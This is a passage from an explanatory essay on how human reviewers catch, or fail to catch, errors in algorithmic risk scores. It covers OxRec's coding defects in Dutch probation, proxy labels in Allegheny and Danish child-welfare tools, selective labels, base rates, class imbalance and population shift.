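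As De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise the findings, judges tended to follow recommendations for violent offences that were mistakenly too low, but to discount those that were mistakenly too high. Taken at face value, this is the reverse of the pattern in Allegheny, where screeners resisted errors that would have led them to do too little.

One possible explanation is that people accept an error more readily when it supports the decision they already favor. A screener who worries about missing an abused child has reason to disregard a low score. A judge who thinks the usual sentences are too long might accept a lower recommendation and give little weight to a higher one. As in Allegheny, resisting a wrong recommendation doesn't prove that the person noticed the error.

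A recommended sentence also differs from a risk score because it states what the guidelines advise, so anyone with the correct facts and rules can check it at the time. Unlike a wrong risk score, which misleads a screener about a family, a wrong recommended sentence misleads a judge about the guidelines. The Maryland result is therefore useful evidence of how professionals treat faulty official advice, but weaker evidence of how well they can spot a bad forecast.

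### The wrong formulas in OxRec

The formula used in Allegheny was sound, but some of its inputs were wrong. In the Dutch probation service, the software could give the wrong percentage even when officers entered the correct answers. Inspectie JenV examined the program code, design documents and change history, and found three defects that had been there since the service adopted OxRec in 2018.

The most serious error was that the software swapped OxRec's two formulas, one for people who have been in detention and one for people who have not. This made the estimated risk too high for people who had not been detained and too low for those who had.

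The second defect was that the software classified people detained for less than six months as not detained. Because of the swap, it then used the formula for detainees, which was the correct one for them. The two mistakes cancelled out, so correcting only the swap would have given this group the wrong formula.

The third was a wrong number. In the formula for any new offence, the weight for drug misuse should have been 0.571, but the software used 0.512. OxRec's developers had fitted the model with Cox regression, a method for estimating how quickly an event tends to happen. In its usual form, the probability of reoffending within a given period is

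P = 1 − S^exp(L)

where L is the sum of a person's weights and S is the chance that someone with L = 0 does not reoffend in that period. A weight of 0.571 multiplies the rate of reoffending by about 1.77, and a weight of 0.512 by about 1.67. This is a small difference. If a drug user's correct risk was 31 percent, the wrong weight would reduce it to about 29.5 percent. But the medium category starts at 30 percent, so his report would say "low" instead of "medium".

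The service had also removed two of the original inputs without retraining the model. One was migration background, removed to avoid discrimination. The software instead gave everyone 30.75 percent of the weight for a migration background, because that was the share of prisoners with such a background in the original Swedish data. The other was severe mental illness, such as psychosis, for which the Dutch validation study had no data. The software treated everyone as if they did not have it. If a probation officer knew that a man was psychotic, the officer could not enter this, and the man's score came out too low.

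### What the 21 percent means

To estimate the effect of these problems, Inspectie JenV created every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. It calculated the risk for each combination twice, once with the model as its developers intended and once with the probation service's version. The two percentages never matched exactly, though the difference was sometimes too small to see after rounding.

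| | Any new offence | Violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Category correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

In the first column, 21 percent of simulated people received the wrong category for any new offence. Some errors exceeded 15 percentage points. Violent offences were less affected because the formulas for detained and non-detained people differ less for those offences.

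The simulation counted every combination once, whether thousands of clients matched it or none did, so the 21 percent figure is not an estimate of the share of the service's real clients who received the wrong category. The figure also combines the effects of the programming errors and the two missing inputs.

The direction of the errors among real clients is also uncertain. In the simulation, the faulty version underestimated the risk of any new offence in 75 percent of combinations. But three of the four possible answers for time in detention are six months or longer. If each answer had an equal share of the combinations, three-quarters of the simulated people were in the group whose estimated risk the swap lowered, and half had a severe mental illness that the software ignored. The real clients included suspects and people who had never been detained, so overestimates may have been more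 common among them than in the simulation. Recalculating the scores for the service's actual cases would show which error was more common.

### Human control at the probation service

The service formally left the final decision to its staff, and told them in its training material that OxRec supported their judgment and did not replace it. But Inspectie JenV found several things that encouraged staff to accept the tool's result.

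A training podcast told staff not to push OxRec aside and said their own judgment was as reliable as tossing a coin. If the tool indicated a low risk but an officer thought it was medium, the podcast said the officer could check whether the percentage was only one or two points below the next category and adjust the professional judgment accordingly. That advice depended on accurate percentages, but in the simulation the average error for any new offence was about five points, larger than the gap the officer would be checking for.

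The software's design also put pressure on officers to follow the score. Officers completed OxRec after gathering their information, saw the result, and immediately had to enter a final judgment. Inspectie JenV saw a risk of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen. The system then automatically copied the percentage and category into the report.

Five officers told the inspectors that OxRec counted as much as their own estimate, could be decisive in doubtful cases, and left them with less to think through and justify. Some also stressed that they still had to justify their assessment in full and could depart from the tool. The interviews show that daily practice could differ from official policy, though five are too few to establish what was typical.

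Officers used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, and their final judgment matched its result in 78 percent of cases. Agreement alone doesn't show whether the tool changed their judgment, and Inspectie JenV accepts that it could not determine what the officers would have concluded without OxRec. The inspectorate cites a study by researchers at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, who found that OxRec's score and the person's criminal history most influenced the final judgment. For violent reoffending, OxRec's score was the strongest single factor, though the researchers did not consider it decisive.

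The officers departed from the tool in 22 percent of cases, and the simulation put 21 percent of combinations in the wrong category, but the similarity is a coincidence. Nobody has checked whether the officers departed from the tool more often in the cases that OxRec got wrong.

### The consequences and the pause

Inspectie JenV found 97 published court judgments that referred to OxRec's estimate of general reoffending. But it did not investigate how much the tool had influenced the probation service's advice, or how prosecutors and judges had used that advice.

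The inspectors warned the boards of the three probation organisations in July 2025. Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the Dutch justice ministry's letter to parliament, reports that the service repaired the swapped formulas that autumn. The tool stayed in use until the service paused it on 12 February 2026. According to the letter, the pause took time to prepare because it affected many officers' daily work. The service had told the inspectors that stopping the tool would cause serious operational problems, which suggests that the tool had become more than an optional second opinion.

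During the pause, officers continue to assess the risk of reoffending with their structured questionnaire, and a colleague may review the result. The service intends to resume using OxRec after checking the whole implementation and making the necessary improvements. The government expected to report to parliament on progress in autumn 2026.

The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid says it is no longer possible to establish whether the errors changed an officer's advice, let alone a sentence, because nobody can reconstruct the human judgment behind each report. The following month, Coenradie, a member of parliament, asked in written questions whether there were known cases of people who had demonstrably received an unjustly heavier punishment because of the algorithms. Van Bruggen, the state secretary, answered no and referred to the earlier letter (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026, *Vragen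 van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris*).

That answer is weak evidence that no harm occurred, because demonstrable cases are unlikely to be found if nobody can reconstruct the effect on individual decisions. The question also covered only heavier punishment. If OxRec underestimated a man's risk, the person harmed might have been someone he later attacked, who would have had no reason to suspect the software.

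### Why one workforce could compensate more easily

Seeing the correct information explains only part of the screeners' success, because the Dutch officers could see it too. The officers answered OxRec's questions themselves, so they probably knew the inputs better than the Allegheny screeners, who never saw what the software had fetched.

Neither group could see the calculation. Knowing the correct inputs helps a person form an independent view of the case, which can protect people from a wrong score. But it doesn't reveal whether the software added 0.571 or 0.512 for drug use, so the tool can go unrepaired. OxRec's weights were public, and an expert could have compared them with the code at any time after 2018. The officers' screens did not display the weights, and Inspectie JenV found that the service had too few software tests to catch the errors.

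The size of the errors probably mattered too. An Allegheny screener who read about several removals and then saw a score of 6 had good reason to be surprised, but an officer who saw 34 percent instead of 39 percent had no reason to suspect an error, because nobody can tell those two risks apart by interviewing someone. Larger errors occurred in both places, but a typical OxRec error was too small to notice in a single case and still large enough to change the category.

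Errors were harder to spot by comparing cases in the Netherlands than in Allegheny, because OxRec's main defect affected whole groups in the same direction. In Allegheny, the same screener might see a correct score in one case and a badly wrong one in the next, so a family with a wrong score could stand out against others with similar histories. A Dutch officer who worked mainly with detainees would have seen estimates that were consistently too low, and would have come to regard them as normal. Comparing detainees with other clients might have helped, but only if the officer already had a good idea of how much the two groups' risk should differ. Officers had little chance to learn this because they often never found out who had reoffended.

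Previous practice may also have contributed. Many Allegheny screeners had learned to make decisions before the tool existed, and the fault occurred in its first months of use. By 2025, OxRec had been part of the Dutch procedure for seven years, so anyone hired since 2018 had always worked with it. They still had to complete the structured assessment of the client's life, which gave them a basis for disagreeing with the score. But their training had compared that judgment to a coin toss, and hearing that makes it harder to defend an estimate against a computer's.

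Human review had an advantage in both cases, because the faults arose between the records and the score and did not corrupt the evidence that staff read for themselves. The Allegheny result therefore can't be extended to cases where the records themselves contain false entries, since staff and the software would both rely on them.

The Dutch records may still show how much the officers compensated. Inspectie JenV notes that the service could have used data collected since 2018 to retrain OxRec. If those data include the answers, the displayed result and the officer's final judgment, researchers could recompute the correct scores and check whether the judgments followed the displayed or the correct scores more closely, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did.

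The repair offers an even better test, because officers used a version without the swap for some months between the autumn of 2025 and the pause. If they had relied heavily on the number, their own estimates should have fallen for people who had not been detained and risen for those who had, at about the time the formulas changed. If their estimates stayed the same, the number probably mattered less than the inspectors feared. Such a study could measure the average effect on the service's assessments, but not what happened to any particular defendant.

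## Labels that stand in for the real outcome

An expert who read the code could have found OxRec's swapped formulas, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found Allegheny's false zeros by recalculating the scores. Neither check would reveal a badly chosen label, because the software would be working as its developers intended.

Most risk tools predict a proxy label, a recorded outcome that stands in for one that nobody records. A judge may want to know whether a man will commit another crime, but no database contains every crime he commits. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore define the outcome in criminal risk assessment as rearrest, failure to appear in court or a new conviction. Some of these proxies match what the judge cares about more closely than others. The court itself sees who misses a hearing, but a rearrest usually happens only if someone reports the crime and the police find a suspect.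 Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think researchers often give too little attention to such steps when they validate risk tools.

In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) distinguish the outcome that people care about from the proxy that the model predicts. They call it "outcome measurement error" when the two differ systematically. If the difference is large, the score targets the wrong outcome, however well it predicts the proxy.

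### Rearrest depends on the police

Many researchers regard arrests for violent crime as the least biased proxy for offending, partly because police have less discretion over them than over drug or traffic offences. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested that belief on police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 American states between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White. The team calculated how often an incident led to an arrest:

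| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Much of the racial gap came from geography. In Memphis, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89 percent of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, the arrest rate was 54 percent, and 57 percent of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates.

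Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data can't separate these explanations. Some of the variation in arrest rates may not be real, because a police agency that reports only incidents that led to an arrest will seem to make an arrest in nearly every case.

The percentages also leave out crimes that never reached the police. In a national survey for 2019, victims said the police learned of only about two in five violent incidents. If the same was true of simple assaults in Memphis, about one in ten would have led to an arrest.

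### Equal offending, unequal scores

Suppose 1,000 people are released in Memphis and 1,000 in Nashville, and 500 people in each group commit one assault in the next two years. If the police hear of every assault and make arrests at the rates above, they will arrest 130 people in Memphis and 270 in Nashville. The rearrest rates will be 13 and 27 percent, although the true rate of reoffending is 50 percent in both cities.

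If the model has an input that distinguishes the cities, it will assign 13 percent to people in Memphis and 27 percent to people in Nashville. Both figures are perfectly calibrated against the label. A tool whose high-risk category starts at 25 percent would then put everyone in Nashville and nobody in Memphis in that category.

Without such an input, the model would give everybody a risk score of 20 percent. That is still far too low, but it treats equally dangerous people equally. A local validation study would still find that the tool overstated rearrest in Memphis and understated it in Nashville, and a conscientious developer might respond by changing the scores to 13 percent in Memphis and 27 percent in Nashville. Fogliato and colleagues warn that adjustments like this, based only on rearrest, can make a tool more biased as a measure of reoffending.

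Real tools often fall between these extremes because they use criminal history. At those arrest rates, someone who has committed four assaults would average about one recorded arrest in Memphis and two in Nashville. The difference in policing therefore affects the tools' inputs as well as the label.

Rearrest works better as a proxy for people who offend often. If each offence has a chance a of leading to an arrest, independently of the others, the chance of at least one arrest after n offences is

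1 − (1 − a)^n

The chance of at least one arrest is 26 percent in Memphis and 54 percent in Nashville after one offence, 59 and 90 percent after three, and at least 95 percent in both cities after ten. So even a tool trained on rearrest can separate frequent offenders from people who rarely offend. But the formula probably overstates how well rearrest separates them, since Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that frequent offenders are less likely to be arrested for each crime.

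The direction of the error also varies by offence. Police often go looking for drug and traffic offences, and racial minorities tend to face a higher risk of arrest for them, which would make their scores too high. Arrests for rape are so rare that a tool trained on violent rearrest could give a sex offender a lower score than someone who committed aggravated assault and is just as likely to reoffend.

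### Placement depends on the agency

Child maltreatment mostly happens in private, so developers use events that an agency records as stand-ins for it, such as another call to the hotline or a child's placement in care. Whether someone calls again depends partly on who sees the family. A child who attends nursery meets adults who may report a bruise, while a child who stays at home may not meet any adults who would. Placement depends on what the agency decides after a call.

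*The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, objects that the Allegheny tool predicts the agency's own future actions and also influences them. The audit used county data and the model weights in use in 2021. Suppose two families live in the same conditions, but one has a higher score. An investigator visits that family and finds problems, and the county removes the child. Nobody visits the other family, and the child stays at home. Both outcomes count as successful predictions, although the score helped cause them.

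This loop could not have affected the original training data, which the county collected before it had a tool. Investigators also never see the score, which should weaken the effect. But the loop makes later evaluations harder to interpret, and it could affect a model retrained on newer cases.

Screeners decide about a whole family, but the result they see predicts what will happen to the highest-scoring child, who may not be the child the caller is worried about. In the audit's hypothetical example, a caller is worried about a 5-year-old with a score of 5, whose 10-year-old and 15-year-old siblings have scores of 10 and 18. The oldest sibling's score puts the whole family under the high-risk protocol. With household labels of this kind, 33 percent of Black households and 20 percent of other households counted as high risk.

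Developers can test a proxy against outcomes that someone else records, which Guerdan and colleagues call outcome cross-validation. If a model trained on placement also predicts injuries that hospitals treat, it probably measures something more than the agency's habits. In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) note that Vaithianathan and colleagues have compared a model's risk scores with later hospital and emergency visits, but object that the agency may have stepped in to help the high-risk families. The comparison would understate how well the scores identify danger if that help prevented injuries, and could overstate it if caseworkers sent more of these children to a doctor.

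Allegheny County has kept the tool, and in August 2026 its page on the tool still described it as supporting screeners' decisions. *AI Mismatches* (2025), a study of ways to identify harms before developers build a system, gives the label as placement in foster care within two years, the same label the tool's second version used.

### The Danish tool

The Allegheny tool inspired a Danish research team to build Decision Support, which was meant to help caseworkers assess each report about a child within the legal limit of 24 hours. Two municipalities, Silkeborg and Hjørring, tested it on 208 cases between November 2018 and February 2019. Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara later obtained the formula through a freedom of information request and audited it in *Failing Our Youngest* (2024).

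The developers had used about 120,000 reports from 2014 and 2015. They labelled a child as maltreated if any of these things happened within 180 days of the report:

- The authorities placed the child outside the home.
- They received a severe report, meaning one about physical or sexual abuse, a crime committed by the child, or a parent's substance abuse.
- They started a preventive measure, a legal category that runs from practical help and youth clubs to foster care.

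The label could therefore count a boy who was caught shoplifting as maltreated. Hansen and colleagues could not establish whether the developers had included every preventive measure in the label, but they argue that offering a child a place in a youth club should not count as maltreatment. The label also combines harm to children with help for them, so a municipality that offered more support would appear to have more maltreatment.

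The formula has nine inputs, and anyone can work through it. Each year of age adds about 0.0112 to the raw score, so a 17-year-old starts 0.191 above a newborn. A report of physical or sexual abuse adds 0.148. Consider two children with no earlier reports, preventive measures or placements:

| Child | Raw score | Score shown (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn reported for physical or sexual abuse | 0.113 | 6 |
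| 17-year-old reported for something other than abuse, crime or a parent's substance use | 0.155 | 8 |

Few caseworkers would think the teenager was in more danger. The label may explain part of this result, since babies don't commit crimes or join youth clubs. The auditors could not test that explanation because they had no access to the training data. They also point out that the formula treats a lack of earlier interventions as a sign of lower risk, even though the authorities may not yet have had time to discover a baby's maltreatment.

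Hansen and colleagues also found that the developers had standardised the inputs before splitting the data into training and test sets, which lets information leak between the two. With so many records, this probably had little effect. The choice of label is a more serious problem because more data would not correct it.

Ratner and Schrøder studied all four Danish attempts to build algorithms for child protection and report that none went into full use. The organisations behind these attempts cancelled, paused or substantially changed them.

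### Outcomes that earlier decisions hide

Labels are selective when an earlier decision has prevented the outcome from appearing at all, whereas a proxy label is at least based on an outcome that someone recorded.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. A judge detains 40 of them because they threatened a witness, a fact that nobody enters in the database. She releases the other 60, and the police rearrest 6. The developers of a risk model have only those 60 outcomes, so their model gives a 10 percent risk of rearrest to the next defendant with the same file. But if the judge had also released the other 40, the police would have rearrested 16 of them. The rearrest rate would have been 40 percent for those who made threats and 22 percent for all 100.

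A validation study that also followed only released defendants would not reveal the problem, because it would find the same 10 percent. The estimate is wrong because the threats influenced both the judge's decision and the outcome, which Guerdan and colleagues call confounding. If the judge had chosen the 40 to detain at random, the remaining 60 would have been a fair sample, and the estimate would have been about right.

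Child welfare agencies face the same difficulty. The Allegheny developers, for example, trained their second model only on reports that the county had accepted. The agency may also change the outcome once it accepts a report. If a family gets daycare and counselling and the child stays at home, the record shows no placement, and the model will rate such families as low risk. Guerdan and colleagues cite research showing that models built this way underestimate risk for the high-risk people who would benefit most from help.

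Researchers can recover some of the hidden outcomes when a court assigns cases at random to judges who differ in strictness. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences between judges in this way in their study of pretrial release. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers:

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Released | 900 | 700 |
| Rearrested | 120 | 70 |

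Random assignment makes the two groups of defendants similar. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would release, plus 200 more, those 200 account for the additional 50 rearrests. Their rearrest rate is therefore about 25 percent, compared with 10 percent for the other 700. This higher rate can't be calculated from the strict judge's records alone, because that judge detained the comparable defendants.

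Researchers can also test a tool on the 900 people the lenient judge released, because they know who was rearrested. They rank these people by score and remove the 200 with the highest scores, which leaves 700, as many as the strict judge released. If the police rearrested 60 of those 700, compared with 70 of the strict judge's 700, the scores would have been a better guide to whom to release than the strict judge's decisions.

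The method gives no information about the 100 people whom even the lenient judge detained. It can also mislead if leniency varies by case, for example if one judge is lenient about drugs and harsh about assault. The outcome is still rearrest, so the method helps researchers learn about hidden rearrests but not about crimes that the police never solved.

### Whether a reviewer can catch a wrong label

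The case for thinking that label errors are the hardest for a reviewer to catch rests on three premises:

1. She reads the same records as the tool, so her own estimate contains the same error.
2. When she learns what happened, she learns it through the same proxy.
3. The error affects similar cases alike, so no score looks odd beside the others.

In criminal justice, judges and risk-scoring software can make the same error because they use the same records. If a man has committed four assaults but has only one arrest on file, both assessments are based on one arrest. The judge may then agree with a score that is too low without deferring to it.

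Caseworkers usually know more than the recorded data contain, because they speak to callers, parents and children. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) examined about 2,000 cases in Washington State in which caseworkers had both written notes and completed a risk form called WARM. The form showed "no risk" in 31.5 percent of cases where the notes described an unsafe home, and in 22.6 percent of cases where they described a family without basic resources. For children's ability to protect themselves, the form showed at least moderate risk in 45 percent of cases where the notes described none.

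The same caseworker produced both accounts and either could be wrong, so these figures don't measure the form's accuracy. Sometimes both are right. A form may show a high risk because someone abused the child, while the notes describe no continuing danger because the mother now protects her. But the mismatches do show that the notes contain information that a tool trained on the forms lacks, and that can give a reviewer reason to disagree with its score.

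Caseworkers' notes reflect their opinions. When Saxena and colleagues modelled the overall risk rating on the WARM form, poor cooperation with the agency had the highest odds ratio of any factor, at 1.52. A mother who argues with her caseworker may get a high rating for that reason, and the caseworker's notes may describe her negatively too. If developers use such ratings as labels, a reviewer who shares the agency's view of difficult parents will find the resulting scores reasonable.

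The premise about feedback is the strongest of the three. In the Memphis example, a judge who follows 100 people with a score of 13 percent will see about 13 return under arrest. She will probably trust the tool more afterwards, although 50 of the 100 committed another assault. The Dutch probation officers often learned nothing about later offences, so they did not get this false reassurance. A screener who closes a report may also hear nothing more about the child, but take the silence as a sign that she was right. She sometimes does hear more, for example when a doctor calls about an injury, but too irregularly to learn how far off the scores are on average.

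A reviewer can notice an error in the label if it distorts the ranking within their own caseload. In the Danish pilot, anyone who had scored an abused newborn and a teenager with a minor problem on the same day could have noticed that the scores ranked them in the wrong order. A judge who works only in Memphis, however, has no Nashville defendants for comparison.

The main objection to this argument is that a reviewer can notice a wrong label without finding the error in an individual case. A developer usually states the label in one sentence, and a screener who reads "placement within two years" can see at once that placement is not the same as harm. Guerdan and colleagues describe the Oracle Test, in which people imagine a tool that predicts its label perfectly and ask what would still worry them. The test requires no data or programming skill, so in this respect a wrong label is easier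 to catch than OxRec's swapped formulas.

Caseworkers do question the tools they use. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research in which Allegheny screeners, who had been told little about how their tool worked, considered it unreliable and made a game of working out its behaviour together. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) concludes from earlier field studies that caseworkers know the tools' limitations and respond by overriding scores or adjusting what they enter.

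It is less clear whether they doubt the right scores. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on decisions made with algorithmic advice and found that 66 treated the proxy as the real outcome. None had tested how to distinguish justified doubt about a tool's target from ordinary algorithm aversion, so the experiments do little to settle the question.

A reviewer who knows that the label is flawed must also decide whether to raise or lower the risk estimate. A judge in Memphis may have read that police arrest Black people too readily, and may lower her estimate of a Black defendant's risk. That could be right if the tool mostly predicts drug arrests. But if it predicts arrests for assault, the score probably understates his risk of reoffending, because few local assaults lead to an arrest, and lowering it would make her estimate less accurate. She would need to know what share of local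 assaults lead to an arrest, and his file doesn't contain that figure.

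## Rare outcomes, unbalanced data and changed populations

A reviewer needs to know how common the predicted outcome is (the base rate) to understand what a risk score means, but no defendant's or family's file shows this.

### When the outcome is rare

Suppose a hotline receives 1,000 reports, and 5 percent of the children reported will later enter care. The hotline's tool has a sensitivity of 70 percent, meaning it flags as high risk 70 percent of the children who will enter care. Its specificity is 80 percent, meaning it leaves 80 percent of the other children unflagged. At a second hotline, the tool has the same sensitivity and specificity, but 35 percent of the children reported will enter care.

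| | Base rate 5% | Base rate 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Children who will enter care | 50 | 350 |
| Flagged, and will enter care | 35 | 245 |
| Flagged, but will not | 190 | 130 |
| Flagged children who will enter care | 16% | 65% |
| Unflagged children who will enter care | 2% | 17% |

At the first hotline, 84 percent of the flags are false alarms, because 20 percent of 950 children (190) is many more than 70 percent of 50 (35). At both hotlines a flag multiplies the odds of care by 3.5 (0.70 ÷ 0.20), but at the first the odds before a flag were only 1 to 19. An unflagged child at the second hotline is slightly more likely to enter care than a flagged child at the first. Real tools rarely keep exactly the same sensitivity and specificity when they move between agencies, but the base rate has this effect wherever they are used.

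People often give base rates too little weight when they estimate a probability, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. Von Felten and colleagues illustrate it with breast cancer screening. If 1 percent of the women screened have cancer, and a mammogram has 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity, only about 7 percent of the women who test positive have the disease. Many people give a far higher figure, and some physicians give the sensitivity as their answer. A screener who made that mistake at the first hotline would misread a sound flag and think the child had a 70 percent chance of entering care, when the chance is 16 percent.

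The label "high risk" makes this mistake easier because it doesn't include a probability. Allegheny's top score, for example, would still go to the highest-ranked 5 percent even if hardly any child in the county entered care.

Experience with rare outcomes can also lead people to distrust a sound tool. At the first hotline, the chance that six flagged reports in a row would all be false alarms is more than one in three, even though the tool works as intended. At the second, the chance is less than 1 in 500. Screeners at the first hotline therefore couldn't tell from such a run whether their tool had broken.

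A low base rate can also make a weak tool look accurate. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* tested RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, on 1,881 people released in 2019. Within five years, 29 percent had returned to prison for a new crime. As a yes-or-no prediction, RisCanvi was right 71.5 percent of the time, but predicting that nobody would return would have been right 71 percent of the time. The tool missed 84 percent of those who returned. These figures imply that about 27 percent of the people it did not flag went back to prison, so staff could learn almost nothing from the absence of a flag beyond the base rate. A flag was more informative, since about 55 percent of flagged people returned.

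### Training data with too much of one outcome

A model's estimates also depend on how common the outcome was in its training data. Class imbalance means that some outcomes are much rarer than others in those data, or appear more or less often than they do in reality.

The Catalan researchers trained their replacements for RisCanvi on data that overrepresented people who returned to prison. They needed five years to confirm that a person had stayed out, but they could count a return as soon as it happened. For releases from 2015 to 2018, the training data therefore included only people who had returned. The researchers kept this group because leaving it out made the models less accurate. With the group included, about 55 percent of the people in the training data had returned to prison, compared with 29 percent of those released in 2019.

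If a model trained on such data reported probabilities, someone would have to correct them:

correct odds = reported odds × (real odds of the outcome ÷ odds in the training data)

The formula assumes that the imbalance changed only how many people had the outcome, and that their records are otherwise typical. With the Catalan figures, it divides the reported odds by about three, so a man with a reported risk of 43 percent would have an actual risk of about 20 percent.

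A probation officer would have trouble noticing this inflation, because 43 percent is a believable figure for one man. If a tool showed only ranks, as Allegheny's does, its users couldn't see the inflation at all, because correcting it leaves the order unchanged.

Von Felten and colleagues tested how people respond to advice from an unbalanced model. They recruited 46 people in the United Kingdom, mostly without medical expertise, to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants read that colds were extremely common and that dengue was very rare in Europe. For each patient, participants saw ten symptoms, made a first judgment, received a model's diagnosis and could then change their answer.

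Each participant judged 60 patients with the help of one model and 60 with another. One model was trained on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases, while about 90 percent of the other's training cases were dengue. The unbalanced model was 95 percent accurate on its training data but only 73 percent accurate on new cases, compared with 82 percent for the balanced one. The researchers chose the patients so that each model was wrong about exactly half of them, which meant that any difference in how much participants relied on the two models would come from the kind of mistakes the models made, not their number.

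| | Balanced model | Unbalanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice after a wrong first judgment (RAIR) | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Kept a correct first judgment against wrong advice (RSR) | 0.58 | 0.75 |

The unbalanced model mainly caused under-reliance. Participants resisted more of its wrong advice, but they also rejected nearly all the correct advice that would have helped them. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed how often the model diagnosed dengue and started to disregard its advice. Participants may instead have just been using what they knew about base rates. The patients they saw with the unbalanced model included too many real dengue cases, so someone who sensibly doubted that dengue was so common would often have been marked wrong.

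The advice still influenced participants. Seeing the unbalanced model's advice roughly doubled the odds that a participant would choose dengue over a cold, relative to the effect of seeing the balanced model's advice. Participants using the unbalanced model also began to choose dengue more often in their first judgments, before they had seen the advice for that patient, while those using the balanced model chose it less often over time. The researchers added this analysis after registering their plan, so the result needs replication, but it matters for human review because a screener's first judgment is less independent if months of inflated scores have changed what she expects.

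It is not known whether judges or hotline staff would respond in the same way. A run of dengue diagnoses in Europe is easy to spot because the disease is unusual there, but a run of families with scores that are somewhat too high would look less strange. The participants were also told clearly which diseases were common, whereas many caseworkers don't know how often children with a given kind of record enter care. These caseworkers might therefore reject less of the bad advice than the participants did and still adopt the model's exaggerated estimates of risk.

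### People unlike those in the training data

A tool built on balanced data can still be used on a population its developers never studied. This is called population shift, and most experiments on risk scores leave it out. Researchers usually split one dataset at random, train a model on one part and show participants cases from the other, so the new cases closely resemble the old ones.

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, deliberately created a population shift. They used two datasets. The first covered 7,214 defendants from the COMPAS data, and the task was to predict reoffending within two years. The second covered 40,551 defendants released before trial, and the task was to predict a new arrest or a missed court date. On each, they trained a simple model using only older defendants, aged at least 26 in the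 COMPAS data and 25 in the pretrial data. Crowdworkers then judged ten older defendants and ten younger ones. For each dataset, 1,296 participants were randomly assigned to six groups, three of which saw the model's prediction as they decided.

| Correct predictions | Older defendants | Younger defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrial data: model | 68.4% | 55.0% |
| Pretrial data: people without help | 60.9% | 55.9% |
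| COMPAS data: model | 65.5% | 56.1% |
| COMPAS data: people without help | 60.0% | 54.5% |

The researchers balanced the outcomes in the test cases, so guessing would have been right half the time. The model was clearly more accurate than unaided people on older defendants, but only slightly more accurate on younger ones.

When the model was wrong, participants agreed with it less often about younger defendants than about older ones. This held in all six groups for the pretrial data and in three of six for COMPAS. Liu and colleagues think this suggests that people may be better at spotting a model's mistakes on unfamiliar cases.

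But the pattern also appeared in groups that did not see the model's predictions while they were deciding, including one that had no help from the model at any stage, so those participants can't have been resisting its advice. The model's mistakes about young defendants were probably different from the ones people make unaided. In the terms used earlier, this would mean that q, the chance that a person would make the score's error alone, had fallen.

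Comparing the groups that saw predictions with those that didn't gives a better measure of reliance. When judging younger pretrial defendants, participants who saw the predictions agreed with the wrong ones significantly more often than two of the three groups that decided without them. The COMPAS results were in the same direction. People therefore still followed wrong predictions about defendants for whom the model had no basis for a prediction. No group was significantly more accurate than the model alone.

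The drop in accuracy shouldn't be taken as typical, because Liu and colleagues chose the age limits to make it as large as possible. They wanted to see whether people behaved differently. The result was different in a third task, guessing people's professions from online biographies. The researchers trained that model on longer biographies and tested it on both longer and shorter ones. Participants agreed with its mistakes about as often on the shorter biographies as on the longer ones. They may have relied on the model because a short biography gave them little else to use. If so, a screener could rely on a risk score for the same reason when a caller is vague.

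### Why nothing on the screen changes

A model that adds up weighted inputs will produce a number for anyone whose details are entered. If it was trained only on people over 25, it will still give a 19-year-old a risk of, say, 34 percent, shown in the same way as any other score. In Liu and colleagues' basic display, participants saw the prediction and coloured bars for the inputs, but not whether the training data had included anyone similar to the person being assessed.

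An agency can find some shifts early by comparing the people it now assesses with those in the training data. If a third of its defendants are under 25 and the training data had none, the problem is obvious. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) proposes a more general test, which involves training several models and measuring how often they disagree about the new cases. Frequent disagreement suggests that the new cases differ from the training data in ways that affect the model's predictions.

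Such tests can detect a change in the inputs, but they need outcome data to show whether the inputs still predict risk in the same way. Two men with identical records, released ten years apart, may have different chances of returning to prison because housing, policing or sentencing has changed. Researchers have to wait for those outcomes, which takes two years for OxRec and five for RisCanvi.

Catalan records suggest how large such a change can be. Of the people released between 2010 and 2014, 44 percent returned to prison within five years, compared with 29 percent of those released in 2019. If a tool was well calibrated for the earlier group, and the records of people who return still look the same, a man with a score of 50 percent would now have a risk of about 34 percent by the formula for unbalanced data. The five years after 2019 include the pandemic, so some of the drop may have been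 temporary, which would make the right correction even harder to choose.

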